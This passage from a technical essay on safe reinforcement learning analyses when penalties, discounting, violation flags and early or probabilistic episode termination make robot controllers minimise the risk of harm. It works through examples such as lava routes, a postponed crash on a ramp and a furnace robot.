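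The conversions from a limit on total cost to a limit on each step use the remaining budget, which is b minus the cost so far. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within b exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining at that point.

This is correct, but it does not give the designer a list of numbers to set in advance. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, and in each it can take a shortcut that exposes it to one unit of radiation. The limit is one unit in total, so it may take either shortcut but not both. Fixed limits for each room could permit either shortcut only by allowing one unit in each room, which would also let the robot take both.

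When the rule applies to every run, the limit in the second room has to depend on what the robot did in the first. The designer can arrange this by recording the remaining budget in the state, a technique called state augmentation. When the rule applies to the average, the limit at each step is the *expected* remaining budget, which depends on the whole policy. Neither conversion strictly meets Wachi and colleagues' definition, which treats the limits as fixed parts of the task. A larger state makes the first conversion exact, but the second remains circular because the designer must already know the policy to calculate the limit at each step.

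The approximation for probabilities uses the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If a robot enters an unsafe area in one run out of a hundred and stays there for five steps, the probability is 0.01 and the expected number is 0.05. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number would therefore rule out this robot, even though it satisfies a limit of 0.01 on the probability. When a violation ends the episode, there is at most one violation, so the two quantities are equal.

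Discounting makes the approximation unreliable because a low discounted number of violations doesn't guarantee a low probability of violation. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a violation. For tasks in which a controller must reach a target safely, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the undiscounted value to define safe arrival and the states from which it is feasible. It uses the discounted value, which preserves that set of states, as the training objective.

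A policy's average cost is never more than its average cost over its worst runs (the tail risk), which is never more than the cost of its single worst run. Without any conversion, a limit of b on the cost of every run therefore implies the same limit on tail risk, which implies the same limit on expected total cost.

If costs are never negative and every violation has a positive cost, a limit of zero allows the same policies whether it applies to the average cost, the tail, every run or the probability of a violation. This is because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. The choice among these formulations therefore matters when the designer accepts some harm, either by choice or because no policy can avoid it.

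Wachi and colleagues describe problems that limit the probability of harm as hard to solve directly, and say that most earlier work relied on approximations or extra assumptions. More recently, McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gave a single efficient approximation algorithm for a broad class of limits, including limits on expectations, limits on probabilities and limits that must hold on every run. Its policies earn at least as much as the best policy that respects the limit, but may exceed the limit by a small amount ε. The algorithm makes these formulations look more alike as planning problems, but it does not provide a penalty that would enforce any of the limits.

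### What reduces to an unsafe terminal state

A safety rule reduces to an unsafe terminal state if the designer can rewrite the task so that breaking the rule ends the episode in a marked state, and a policy obeys the rule if and only if it never reaches that state. The table covers tasks without discounting in which at least one policy obeys the rule.

| Safety rule | Everyday case | Assumption it breaks | Does it reduce to an unsafe terminal state? |
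|---|---|---|---|
| No violation at any step | A collision | A violation ends the episode | Exactly: a run with one collision has already broken the rule, so the episode can end there. |
| Total cost within a limit on every run | A radiation dose | The final state shows whether a violation occurred | With extra state: once the state includes the dose so far, the designer can mark every state with too high a dose as unsafe. |
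| Expected cost within a limit, in total or at each step | An average emission limit for a fleet of vans | The final state shows whether a violation occurred; the aim is the lowest attainable probability | Not at all: no single run shows whether the average is too high. |
| Probability of a violation within a limit | A 1% failure allowance | The aim is the lowest attainable probability | Not at all if failure itself is the unsafe state, because the rule permits some failures; a shield with extra state offers another way. |
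| Tail risk within a limit | A fund's losses in its worst years | The final state shows whether a violation occurred; the aim is the lowest attainable probability | Not at all: the limit applies to an average over the worst runs, which no single run shows. |

The collision row depends on the assumption that some policy avoids collisions. Xiong, Du and Huang study limits at each step without assuming that a safe action always exists, and they name robot control and autonomous driving as areas where one may not. If every policy is certain to collide, ending the episode at the first collision makes all policies count as equally safe, even if one would have collided once and another ten times.

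In the dose row, adding the dose to the state usually creates infinitely many states, because a dose can take any value in a range, and the risk gap may then no longer be positive. This problem doesn't arise if doses come in whole units up to a fixed limit. Adding information to the state also handles many rules about the order of events. For example, Kushwaha and colleagues give the pattern "always avoid region X unless Y happens", which requires the state to record whether Y has happened.

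Ending an episode early cannot replace a limit on average cost in general. According to the abstract of *MOPA*, a paper on a learning method for safe tasks, a constrained task has the same optimal value function as a version that terminates early. This is plausible if the limit applies to every run. But suppose a van may emit 5 units a day on average, and it emits nothing on half of its days and 10 units on the other half. The van obeys the limit, yet stopping it whenever it reached 5 units would needlessly cut short half of its days. The two versions can agree when nothing is random, because every run is then the same as the average run.

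Shields, which block or replace unsafe actions before they take effect, make it less clear whether the 1 per cent allowance falls outside the result. Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider shields compatible with their approach, since an unsafe action can lead to an unsafe terminal state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a shield for finite tasks by adding safety information to the state, and proves that finding the best safe policy reduces to finding an optimal policy in the enlarged task. The construction uses only the safety dynamics, the part of the task's behaviour that affects safety, so it doesn't depend on the rewards. A designer who knows those dynamics can therefore turn a problem with a failure allowance into an ordinary task, but the shield enforces the allowance by restricting what the agent can do, not by penalising failure.

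## What changes when future rewards are discounted?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount future rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest extending the ROSARL theorem to such tasks by converting them into stochastic shortest path problems, but do not work this out. The conversion is short, and a version of the theorem still holds. However, the penalty then minimises a discounted probability of harm, which a policy can lower just by failing later.

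### Discounting as a chance of stopping

*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* describes the conversion, which adds one harmless terminal state with a reward of zero. On every move, the robot goes to this state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise it moves as it did in the original task. The new task has no discounting, but the robot can collect a reward after t moves only if it has avoided the added state on all of them, and the probability of that is γᵗ. Every policy therefore has the same expected return in both tasks.

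Each move now ends the episode with a probability of at least 1 − γ, whatever the robot does. An episode therefore lasts at most 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Using 1/(1 − γ) as an upper limit on the diameter D avoids the NP-hard search for the longest path.

The probability of harm changes too. If a policy would violate the safety rule at step T in the original task, it does so in the new task only if the episode lasts that long. The probability of ending in an unsafe state becomes

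ρ = E[γᵀ],

where γᵀ counts as zero if no violation ever happens. This is the discounted risk. (An agent that receives the penalty together with the move that causes the violation gives it a weight of γᵀ⁻¹ instead. That multiplies all risks by the same constant, so it doesn't change their order.) *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses the same interpretation in reverse: its discounted safety value is the probability that no violation occurs before an episode of random length ends.

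With these two changes, the general inequality gives a discounted version of the ROSARL result. In a task with finitely many states and actions, every optimal policy has the lowest attainable discounted risk if

p > (R_MAX − R_MIN) / ((1 − γ)·g),

where g is the smallest positive difference between a policy's discounted risk and the lowest attainable one, and the reward bounds include zero.

The conversion also changes which policies ROSARL compares. Every policy ends the episode after the conversion, so the comparison now includes a robot standing still, which becomes an acceptable policy with zero risk.

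The two routes past the lava show the effect. Suppose that they take exactly 4 and 12 steps, that any fall happens on the last step, and that γ = 0.95. The expected returns are

short route: −3.71 − 0.081p

long route: −9.19 − 0.0108p

standing still: −20.

The robot takes the short route if the penalty p is below about 78, takes the long route if p is between about 78 and 1,000, and stands still if p is above 1,000. The discounted bound gives a penalty of 20/0.0108, or about 1,850, so a designer who follows it gets a robot that stands still. Without discounting, a robot that stood still would lose infinitely many points, and any penalty above 100 would make it take the long route.

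Discounting can make an agent abandon its task even when there is no hazard. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row. The agent loses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on the successive steps from one end to the goal at the other, and 1 point for each step it stays at the starting end. Without discounting, it loses 15 points by walking to the goal and infinitely many by staying forever. With a discount factor below about 0.916, the discounted total is smaller for staying forever.

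### The postponed crash

Discounting does more damage when some risk is unavoidable. Suppose a robot has to choose between a wet floor and a ramp. On the wet floor it has a 5 per cent chance of sliding into lava on the first step, and it is safe afterwards. The ramp leads into lava after exactly 100 steps, and the robot cannot stop or turn back. At γ = 0.95 the discounted risks are

wet floor: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

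ramp: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

The policy with the lowest discounted risk is certain to destroy the robot. In the converted task, the artificial stop ends more than 99 per cent of the descents before they reach the lava, but the real ramp has no such stop. A larger penalty p makes the problem worse, because the ramp's advantage is about 0.042p.

The discounted risks are in the right order only if γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 0.05γ, which requires a γ above about 0.97. The required value is even closer to one if the two risks are more alike or the later failure is further away:

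| Riskier choice | Safer choice | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain crash at step 100 | 5% at step 1 | 0.970 |
| 10% chance at step 100 | 5% at step 1 | 0.993 |
| 6% chance at step 100 | 5% at step 1 | 0.998 |
| Certain crash at step 1,000 | 5% at step 1 | 0.997 |

The order is always right when the riskier policy also fails sooner, as it does on the short route past the lava.

### When failure is avoidable

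The problem disappears if some policy has no risk. Discounting reduces the risk of a later violation but never to zero, so a policy has zero discounted risk only if its undiscounted risk is also zero. The policies with the lowest discounted risk are then exactly those that never fail, whatever the value of γ. If the robot could also leave by a dry corridor, that route would have the lowest risk by both measures, and a large enough penalty would make the robot take it.

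*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) builds its theory on this fact, using the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A robot on the ramp is outside the kernel from its first step, although the lava is 100 steps away. Inside the kernel, discounting doesn't affect which policies count as safe. Outside it, failure is certain in the paper's deterministic setting, and discounting only gives the agent a reason to delay it.

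When the environment is random, the corresponding set contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure with probability 1. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) shows that a policy that depends only on the current state is enough to keep the agent in this set. From any state outside it, every policy has a positive probability of eventually failing.

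### How a delay raises the penalty

Even when safety is attainable, discounting can make the required penalty very large, because the penalty comes some time after the mistake that causes it and is discounted over that delay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma) calculates how large it must be. In one example, a car is driving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The car hasn't hit anyone yet, but it is already in an irrecoverable state, meaning that every sequence of actions leads to a violation.

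In their setting, the agent receives a penalty of w at every step after a violation, forever. With discounting, this equals a single penalty of w/(1 − γ) on arrival. Let H be the longest possible delay between an irrecoverable mistake and the failure, and let the rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

1. After a mistake, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps before the penalties start. Its return is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − wγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
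2. After a safe action, it can stay safe forever. Its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ), even if it receives the lowest reward at every step.
3. The safe action is better whenever the second number is larger than the first, which rearranges to

w > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The factor γᴴ replaces the risk gap and is the discounted risk of the mistake at the moment the agent makes it. The term −r_max appears because failure also ends ordinary rewards.

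Here H includes the mistaken move. Thomas and colleagues start counting one move later, in the irrecoverable state, so their exponent should strictly be one larger. This correction would raise 1/γᴴ by about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99 but double it at γ = 0.5.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives:

| Longest delay H | Penalty per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
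| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

A penalty of 0.11 per step is enough for a robot that falls over within ten steps of losing its balance. A vehicle that can drift for 500 steps before an unavoidable collision needs a penalty about 1,400 times as large, although the collision is no worse than the fall.

The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that a violation is final, and that H is finite. The designer has to specify which states are violations but not which ones are irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues also extend the result to an agent that learns a model of its environment. This extension requires that the model predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plan for the worst of them.

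In an appendix, they outline a version for random environments. Suppose good actions have an attainable risk below some level δ, and every other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their derivation gives a finite penalty only if qγᴴ is greater than δ. At the junction of the wet floor and the ramp, q is 1, H is 100 and δ is just above 0.05, so the condition again requires a γ above about 0.97. q can exceed δ when no available action has a risk near δ, as at this junction. They remark that it cannot, but then no penalty would ever satisfy the condition.

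Their 2022 experiments, run with γ = 0.99 and 5 seeds, used four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with their head. A violation ended the episode. The agent learned a model and trained partly on imagined runs of H = 10 steps. Its returns were similar to or higher than those of several methods that learned without a model, and it had a fraction of their violations. When the group fixed the penalty by hand, larger penalties led to fewer violations but slower learning.

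The guarantee does not strictly cover these experiments. The group averaged the models' predictions instead of planning for the worst case, because worst-case planning made the agent explore too little. The underlying algorithm also rewards randomness in the agent's actions. They chose H by trying 5 and 10, without establishing how long an unavoidable fall could take. If the true delay had been 100 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound would have required a penalty about 16 times as large.

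### Safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues ask when a penalty produces exactly what the designer wants, the best task performance among policies that never fail. They call the resulting value function safe if all of its optimal policies avoid failure and earn the highest return possible without failing.

Their sufficient condition compares values inside and outside the viability kernel. Leaving the kernel must be worse than staying in it, even when the agent compares the most attractive state outside with the least attractive state inside. If an agent outside the kernel must fail within T steps, then its discounted risk is at least γᵀ, and a larger penalty can lower the value of every outside state as far as necessary. In discrete time, any penalty above the following threshold is enough:

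p* = [R_U(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + ΔR/γ − V_low] / γᵀ.

R_U is the highest reward outside the kernel, and V_low is the lowest value of any state inside it under the best policy that never fails. ΔR is the highest reward for a move that ends outside the kernel minus the lowest reward for a move that stays inside. The formula has the same factor of 1/γᵀ as the bound of Thomas and colleagues, but it uses V_low where they assume the lowest possible reward at every step. The penalty can therefore be much smaller if the agent can earn high rewards without failing.

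Above the threshold, increasing the penalty does not make the optimal policy worse. An agent that starts inside the kernel never fails, so it never incurs the penalty, and its value is the same for p = 1,000 as for p = 1,000,000. When some risk is unavoidable, the penalty always lowers the agent's expected return, so a larger one can still change its choices. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to reduce task performance when disturbances make it impossible to guarantee safety from any state. They also warn that a very large penalty can make exploration and numerical computation harder, even where it leaves the optimum unchanged.

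Their example of a robot on a shelf shows how the penalty, the discount and the dynamics interact. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where the reward is zero. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. Time is continuous, and a reward at time t has weight e^(−t/τ), so a small τ makes the robot short-sighted. For a fall that lasts 1 unit and a shelf that takes 5 units to cross, their formula gives these thresholds:

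| τ | Required penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,405 |
| 0.2 | 59 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| No discounting | 6 |

Without discounting, the general inequality requires a penalty above 6, because at the near edge the robot can lose 5 points by driving to the far end or gain 1 by falling. A very short-sighted robot needs a far larger penalty because it gives little weight to the end of the fall. The required penalty is lowest at an intermediate τ of about 1.5, because a more far-sighted robot also gives more weight to the long, unpleasant drive across the shelf.

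A designer can avoid the exponential growth by penalising failure earlier. If the robot received the penalty as it left the shelf instead of when it hit the ground, the threshold at τ = 0.1 would drop from 4,405 to 0.2. This requires knowing where failure becomes inevitable, which is often hard, but it also helps to apply the penalty at any sign before impact that a crash is certain.

The required penalty also depends on the task reward. In a second example, a simplified satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. If it earns a reward only for resting at its target position, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 point whenever it is near the target height, whatever its speed, the required penalty rises to 111, because the satellite can collect rewards while moving too fast to recover. If the reward instead subtracts points for high speed and thruster use,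 the required penalty is 136, because some safe states then have lower values than states from which failure is unavoidable.

The theory covers only deterministic dynamics and zero risk, and it requires T to be finite. In continuous time, requiring a finite T rules out models with smooth (Lipschitz) dynamics, in which an unavoidable fall can take arbitrarily long. Massiani and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for real robots. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates the values, since an error outside the kernel can then affect the values inside it.

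Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to know T. They study a switch that chooses between an experimental controller and a trusted backup, for example on an aircraft. For a deterministic task with n states and no negative rewards, they set the penalty to

p = r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state must either fail within n steps or repeat a state and loop safely forever, so n can replace the delay. Their theorem also shows that the optimal policy is safe if the best attainable return with this penalty is zero or more, and that no safe policy exists if that return is negative.

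The drawback is that the penalty is very conservative. With 100,000 states and γ = 0.99, it is around 10⁴³⁸, which is too large for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent. For random environments, Miller and colleagues also divide by the smallest probability of any path of n steps, which increases the penalty much further. In their experiments, they replaced n with the maximum episode length of 150 or 400 steps. With their γ of 0.995, this gives penalties of about 420 and 1,490 for a maximum reward of 1. The learned switches had no violations in the reported comparisons, but Miller and colleagues had first discarded any trained model that was unsafe in evaluation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

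### Discounting less

The simplest remedy is to move γ closer to one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the classical result that, with finitely many policies, at least one is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to one. The same reasoning applies to risk. As γ approaches one, each policy's discounted risk approaches its probability of failure, so beyond some point the policies with the lowest discounted risk are also the least likely to fail. The designer needs to know the risks and delays to find that point, as the table of postponed crashes shows.

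A higher γ doesn't always reduce the penalty. For H = 500, the bound of Thomas and colleagues gives these single penalties:

| γ | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15,120 | 15,220 |
| 0.998 | 860 | 1,360 |
| 0.999 | 649 | 1,649 |
| 0.9999 | 513 | 10,513 |

With rewards from 0 to 1, the penalty approaches 500 as γ approaches 1, which is the most the agent can earn between the mistake and the failure. With rewards from −1 to 0, the penalty eventually rises again, because staying safe can mean losing a point at every step and the total loss grows as 1/(1 − γ). In that case the penalty is smallest at γ = H/(H + 1), so a sensible planning horizon is about as long as the delay before failure.

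Setting γ too close to one can also cause numerical problems. With discounting, each update of the value estimates shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed factor. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that a standard safety equation lacks this property without discounting, which makes it unsuitable as a direct learning target. It also notes that the discounted solution approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches one. According to *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025), a very large γ is harmless in theory but can cause "false convergence", in which the changes between updates become so small that the program stops within a few iterations, before it has found the correct safe set.

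*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an explicit rule for choosing γ in a related problem, where the sign of a value shows whether a policy reaches its goal safely. A successful policy keeps the correct sign if γᵀ/(1 − γᵀ) exceeds G/ε. Here T is now the maximum episode length, G is the largest value of the function that measures success, and ε is the smallest margin by which a success counts. If G is ten times ε and episodes last up to 100 steps, γ must be above about 0.999.

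### Discounting the reward but not the risk

The alternative is to keep discounting the task reward and to subtract the penalty times the undiscounted probability of failure. The postponed crash then counts in full. A finite penalty is still enough in a task with finitely many states and actions. Let m be the smallest positive amount by which a single action can raise the lowest attainable probability of failure. If an agent is about to take such an action, it could switch to the safest behaviour instead. This would lower its risk by at least m and cost it at most (R_MAX − R_MIN)/(1 − γ) in discounted reward, so it is enough that

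p > (R_MAX − R_MIN) / ((1 − γ)·m).

For the wet floor and the ramp, m is 0.95. With rewards between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.95, any penalty above about 21 makes the robot choose the wet floor. When the same γ applies to the risk, no penalty makes the robot choose the wet floor unless that choice also brings more task reward.

This remedy restores the original meaning of risk, but it doesn't stop the robot from standing still. In the example with two routes past the lava, the robot never sets off once the penalty exceeds about 540. A designer who wants it to cross must either compare only policies that eventually finish, as ROSARL does, or tolerate some risk.

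The combined objective is no longer an ordinary discounted return, so a standard algorithm can't optimise it directly. One solution is to add a clock to the state and multiply the penalty for a failure at step t by 1/γᵗ, which cancels the discount. This keeps the method reward-only, but at γ = 0.95 the penalty for a failure at step 100 is about 169 times the original. Changing the terminal state's value by a fixed amount is not enough. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) derives conditions on terminal values under which discounted and undiscounted optimal policies agree, but the wet floor and the ramp lead to the same lava, so any fixed value affects both.

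The other solution is to train a separate estimate of the risk. This is hard without discounting, because the usual equation may not have a unique solution. For a robot that stands still, the equation reduces to "risk now equals risk one step later", which any number satisfies. With discounting, the risk now equals γ times the risk one step later, so it must be zero. Many methods therefore discount the risk estimate too. In the 2022 experiments of Thomas and colleagues, the competing methods used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6 for safety, chosen by tuning. At 0.6, a fall that is certain to happen ten steps ahead counts as a risk of 0.6 per cent.

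The error in a discounted risk estimate depends on whether the discount applies to failure or to success. Discounting failure makes distant dangers look small, while discounting the probability of reaching the goal safely overstates the risk by giving late arrivals too little credit. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses a discounted success value, which is higher the earlier the agent arrives. This value is correctly zero for the ramp, but it favours speed over safety. At γ = 0.95, the short route past the lava scores 0.90 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.73 and the long one 0.98 × 0.95¹² ≈ 0.53. The long route is safer, but it scores higher only when γ is above about 0.989. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a compensation factor to such an estimate, which brings it considerably closer to the true probability of success in the paper's experiments.

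## What if the agent can enter an unsafe state and carry on?

A robot that hits a vase can drive on, hit another vase, or spend the next twenty steps among the shards. The designer therefore has to choose whether to minimise the chance of entering an unsafe state, the number of steps spent in unsafe states, or the severity of the worst moment. These aims coincide when all harms are equally bad and the first one ends the episode.

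Suppose a robot works near a furnace and should stay below 60 °C. Under policy A, it has a 10 per cent chance of spending 20 steps at 90 °C and otherwise stays below the limit. Under policy B, it always spends one step at 65 °C. Both policies earn the same task reward.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any unsafe step | 0.1 | 1 | A |
| Expected number of unsafe steps | 2 | 1 | B |
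| Excess heat at the worst moment, averaged over runs | 3 °C | 5 °C | A |
| Excess heat at the worst moment of the worst run | 30 °C | 5 °C | B |

The agent chooses B if the penalty applies to every unsafe step, and A if it applies only to the first. Increasing the penalty does not change either choice, so a designer who has picked the wrong measure cannot correct the mistake that way.

If the agent receives a penalty on every unsafe step, the general inequality still holds with the expected number of unsafe steps in place of the probability of harm. A large enough penalty therefore keeps that number as low as possible. The "unsafe transitions" in the 2026 paper by Nangue Tasse and colleagues would have this effect if the agent receives a penalty for each one. The agent needs some memory to minimise the probability of at least one violation instead.

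### A flag for the first violation

The designer can add a flag to the state. The flag starts at 0, switches to 1 when the agent first enters an unsafe state, and never switches back. The agent receives the penalty p when the flag switches and no penalty for later violations. It has to observe the flag, because otherwise the same move from the same square would sometimes incur the penalty and sometimes not, with no difference the agent could observe.

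The argument for the general inequality needs only small changes:

1. The flag switches at most once per episode, so the expected penalty is p·q(π), where q(π) is now the probability of at least one violation.
2. The expected return is J(π) − p·q(π), as before, except that J(π) includes the rewards the agent collects after a violation.
3. Let D be the longest expected time to the real end of the episode, with or without a violation on the way. If the reward bounds include zero, J(π) lies between R_MIN·D and R_MAX·D.
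4. Every optimal policy therefore has the lowest attainable probability of a violation if

p > (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D / g,

where g is the risk gap.

The argument assumes that the agent can still finish the episode from an unsafe state. The risk gap is the same as if the first violation ended the episode, because nothing the agent does afterwards can change whether a violation has happened. D may be larger, since it now includes what happens after the violation.

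What happens after the agent enters an unsafe state can also change the exact threshold. If the lava in the two-route example is replaced with a vase, and the robot drives on after a collision without losing time, the routes still break even at a penalty of 100. If the robot needs 30 more steps to get clear of the shards, the expected returns become −7 − 0.10p for the short route and −12.6 − 0.02p for the long one, and the threshold drops to 70 because the delay already punishes the collision. If breaking the vase instead opened a shortcut, the threshold would rise.

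The flag also lets us write a probability as a sum of rewards, the form that ordinary learning algorithms require. Control theorists often calculate the chance of reaching a goal before any violation by multiplying terms along the run. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) proves that this chance equals the expected sum of rewards in a reformulated task. With a flag, we can give the agent a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal with the flag still at 0, and a reward of 0 otherwise.

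The drawback is that an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others. A designer can give each vase its own flag, so that the agent is penalised for every vase it breaks, but ten vases then multiply the number of states by 1,024. Adding a small extra penalty c for each unsafe step requires fewer states. This penalty counts as part of the task reward, so R_MIN in the formula falls by c, and a large enough p still makes the agent minimise the probability of any violation first. In the furnace example, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.1p + 2c under policy A and p + c under policy B, so it chooses A as long as c is less than 0.9p.

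### Ending the episode at the violation

A designer who controls the training environment can also end the episode at the first violation, which makes breaking the vase terminal, like stepping into lava. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyses this idea for tasks with a limit on total cost. As soon as the running cost exceeds the limit, the agent moves to an absorbing state and receives an end reward. The paper proves that if the end reward is low enough, the optimal policy is the same as in the original constrained task.

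This holds because a policy that respects the limit never triggers the termination, so it earns the same in both tasks. A policy that breaks the limit earns some task reward and then the end reward, so a low enough end reward makes its total lower than anything a compliant policy can earn.

Sun and colleagues do not calculate how low it must be, but it is easy to work out from their assumptions. The task is deterministic and lasts H steps, so any penalty above (R_MAX − R_MIN)·H is enough when the reward bounds include zero. This is ROSARL's formula with D = H and a risk gap of 1. In a random task, the risk gap can be much smaller, and the equivalence can fail for a limit on average cost, as it did for the van.

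In one experiment, an agent had 32 steps to cross a maze without touching lava. It earned 30 points for each step at the goal and lost 0.1 points for each step anywhere else.

| Method | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard algorithm | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Constrained Policy Optimisation | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Early termination with a recurrent network | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

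The end reward was only −10, but the bound above requires a penalty of about 963. The smaller penalty was probably enough because an agent that touches the lava also loses its chance to collect 30 points a step at the goal. The table does not isolate the effect of termination. An agent whose episodes keep ending early sees little of the maze and learns slowly, so the researchers added the recurrent network, which gives the agent a memory of recent steps.

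Ending an episode early penalizes the agent only if the expected total reward from the remaining steps is positive. When the agent loses points at every step, ending early can give it a higher total, which may be why Hao's robot arm learned to collide.

With early termination, the agent also never practises what to do after a violation. Sun and colleagues accept this because an ideal policy would never break the constraints. That is reasonable if the agent can avoid every violation. But if even the safest route hits a vase one time in fifty, the deployed robot will eventually break one without having learned what to do next. With a flag, the agent keeps learning after the first violation.

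Some tasks also require a violation. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that starts inside a ring of hazards and may cross it once. If the first contact ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do outside the ring. They still recommend ending the episode at the first cost as a practical approximation when the limit is above zero. In their car navigation task, this led to lower costs and higher rewards than tracking the remaining budget.

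### Ending it with some probability

A legged robot may have limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of every joint, and an untrained robot exceeds some of them almost constantly. If each violation ended the episode, the robot would hardly learn anything. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, therefore end it only with some probability, a method they call Constraints as Terminations. The probability at each step is

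δ = max over constraints i of pᵢ · min(1, violation of i / largest recent violation of i).

Here pᵢ is the highest termination probability for constraint i. It is 1 for hard constraints, such as a collision with the robot's body, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for soft ones, such as a torque limit.

The simulation continues after a violation, but the algorithm multiplies the present reward and all later ones by 1 − δ, the probability that the episode would have continued. The agent keeps learning, and because smaller violations reduce the reward less, it can learn to recover step by step. If a soft violation is half as large as the largest recent one and pᵢ is 0.25, then δ is 0.125, and a robot expected to earn 100 more points loses 12.5 of them.

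The size of δ also determines which kind of harm the agent avoids. Suppose that the furnace robot has most of its reward still ahead when it overheats, and that every unsafe step has the same δ. The expected losses are as follows:

| δ | Policy A (10% chance of 20 unsafe steps) | Policy B (one unsafe step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% of the return | 1% |
| 0.1 | 8.8% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

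At a small δ, the agent in effect counts unsafe steps and chooses B. At δ = 1, only the first violation matters, so it chooses A. Its choice switches at a δ of about 0.08, within the range Chane-Sane and colleagues use for soft constraints. The same agent could therefore change its preference during training as they raise the maximum δ.

In simulation on flat ground, a four-legged robot trained with partial termination earned an average total reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. With a competing constrained method, it earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8 per cent of the time. When every violation ended all future rewards, as in the method of Sun and colleagues, it earned nothing. These are averages over four training runs. Some form of partial termination seems necessary with more than 60 constraints, but the comparison covers only one robot. The method also has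 no guarantee like Minmax's, because a soft violation is worthwhile whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out a side effect. Robot designers usually subtract penalties for things like power use from the task reward. If the task reward is r⁺ and the other penalties are λψ, the agent receives

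(1 − δ)·(r⁺ − λψ)

during a violation. The multiplication shrinks the penalties along with the reward, and at δ = 1 they vanish. The agent can thus reduce its bill for using too much power by also breaking a torque limit. Since high power and high torque tend to occur together, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that ordinary penalties can encourage the violations that the constraints are meant to prevent.

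This happens only under a condition they do not spell out. The factor 1 − δ applies to all rewards from the present step onwards, so a violation benefits the agent only if it gains more from the violation than it loses from having those rewards scaled down. Suppose the violation brings no extra task reward. If the robot expects to earn 200 points, a violation with δ = 0.25 leaves it with 150. If it expects to lose 200, the same violation reduces the loss to 150. The danger is therefore greatest when the expected total is negative, which is likely early in training, when the robot is penalised for clumsy movements but cannot yet do the task.

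Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues make every term in the reward non-negative. Instead of losing λψ for using power ψ, the robot earns a bonus proportional to e^(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. The bonus is largest when the robot uses no power and approaches zero as power rises. Future returns can then never be negative, so the agent always loses by shrinking them. This change does not make the agent more careful about power during a violation, because the factor 1 − δ also shrinks differences in the bonus. Chane-Sane and colleagues had already assumed non-negative rewards for simplicity, so the newer paper mainly explains why the assumption matters and how to satisfy it. Its argument is algebraic, and it does not report training a robot with the old form of reward for comparison.

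They do test the complete method on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, under lunar gravity. In 5,000 episodes of 10 seconds on easy terrain, the robot never broke a hard constraint. (Even so, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06 per cent of episodes at 95 per cent confidence.) It often broke some of the soft ones:

| Soft constraint | Share of time in violation | Without soft constraints in training |
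|---|---|---|
| Body speed | 11.6% | 22.7% |
| Leg joints far from their normal position | 6.5% | 38.6% |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.9% |

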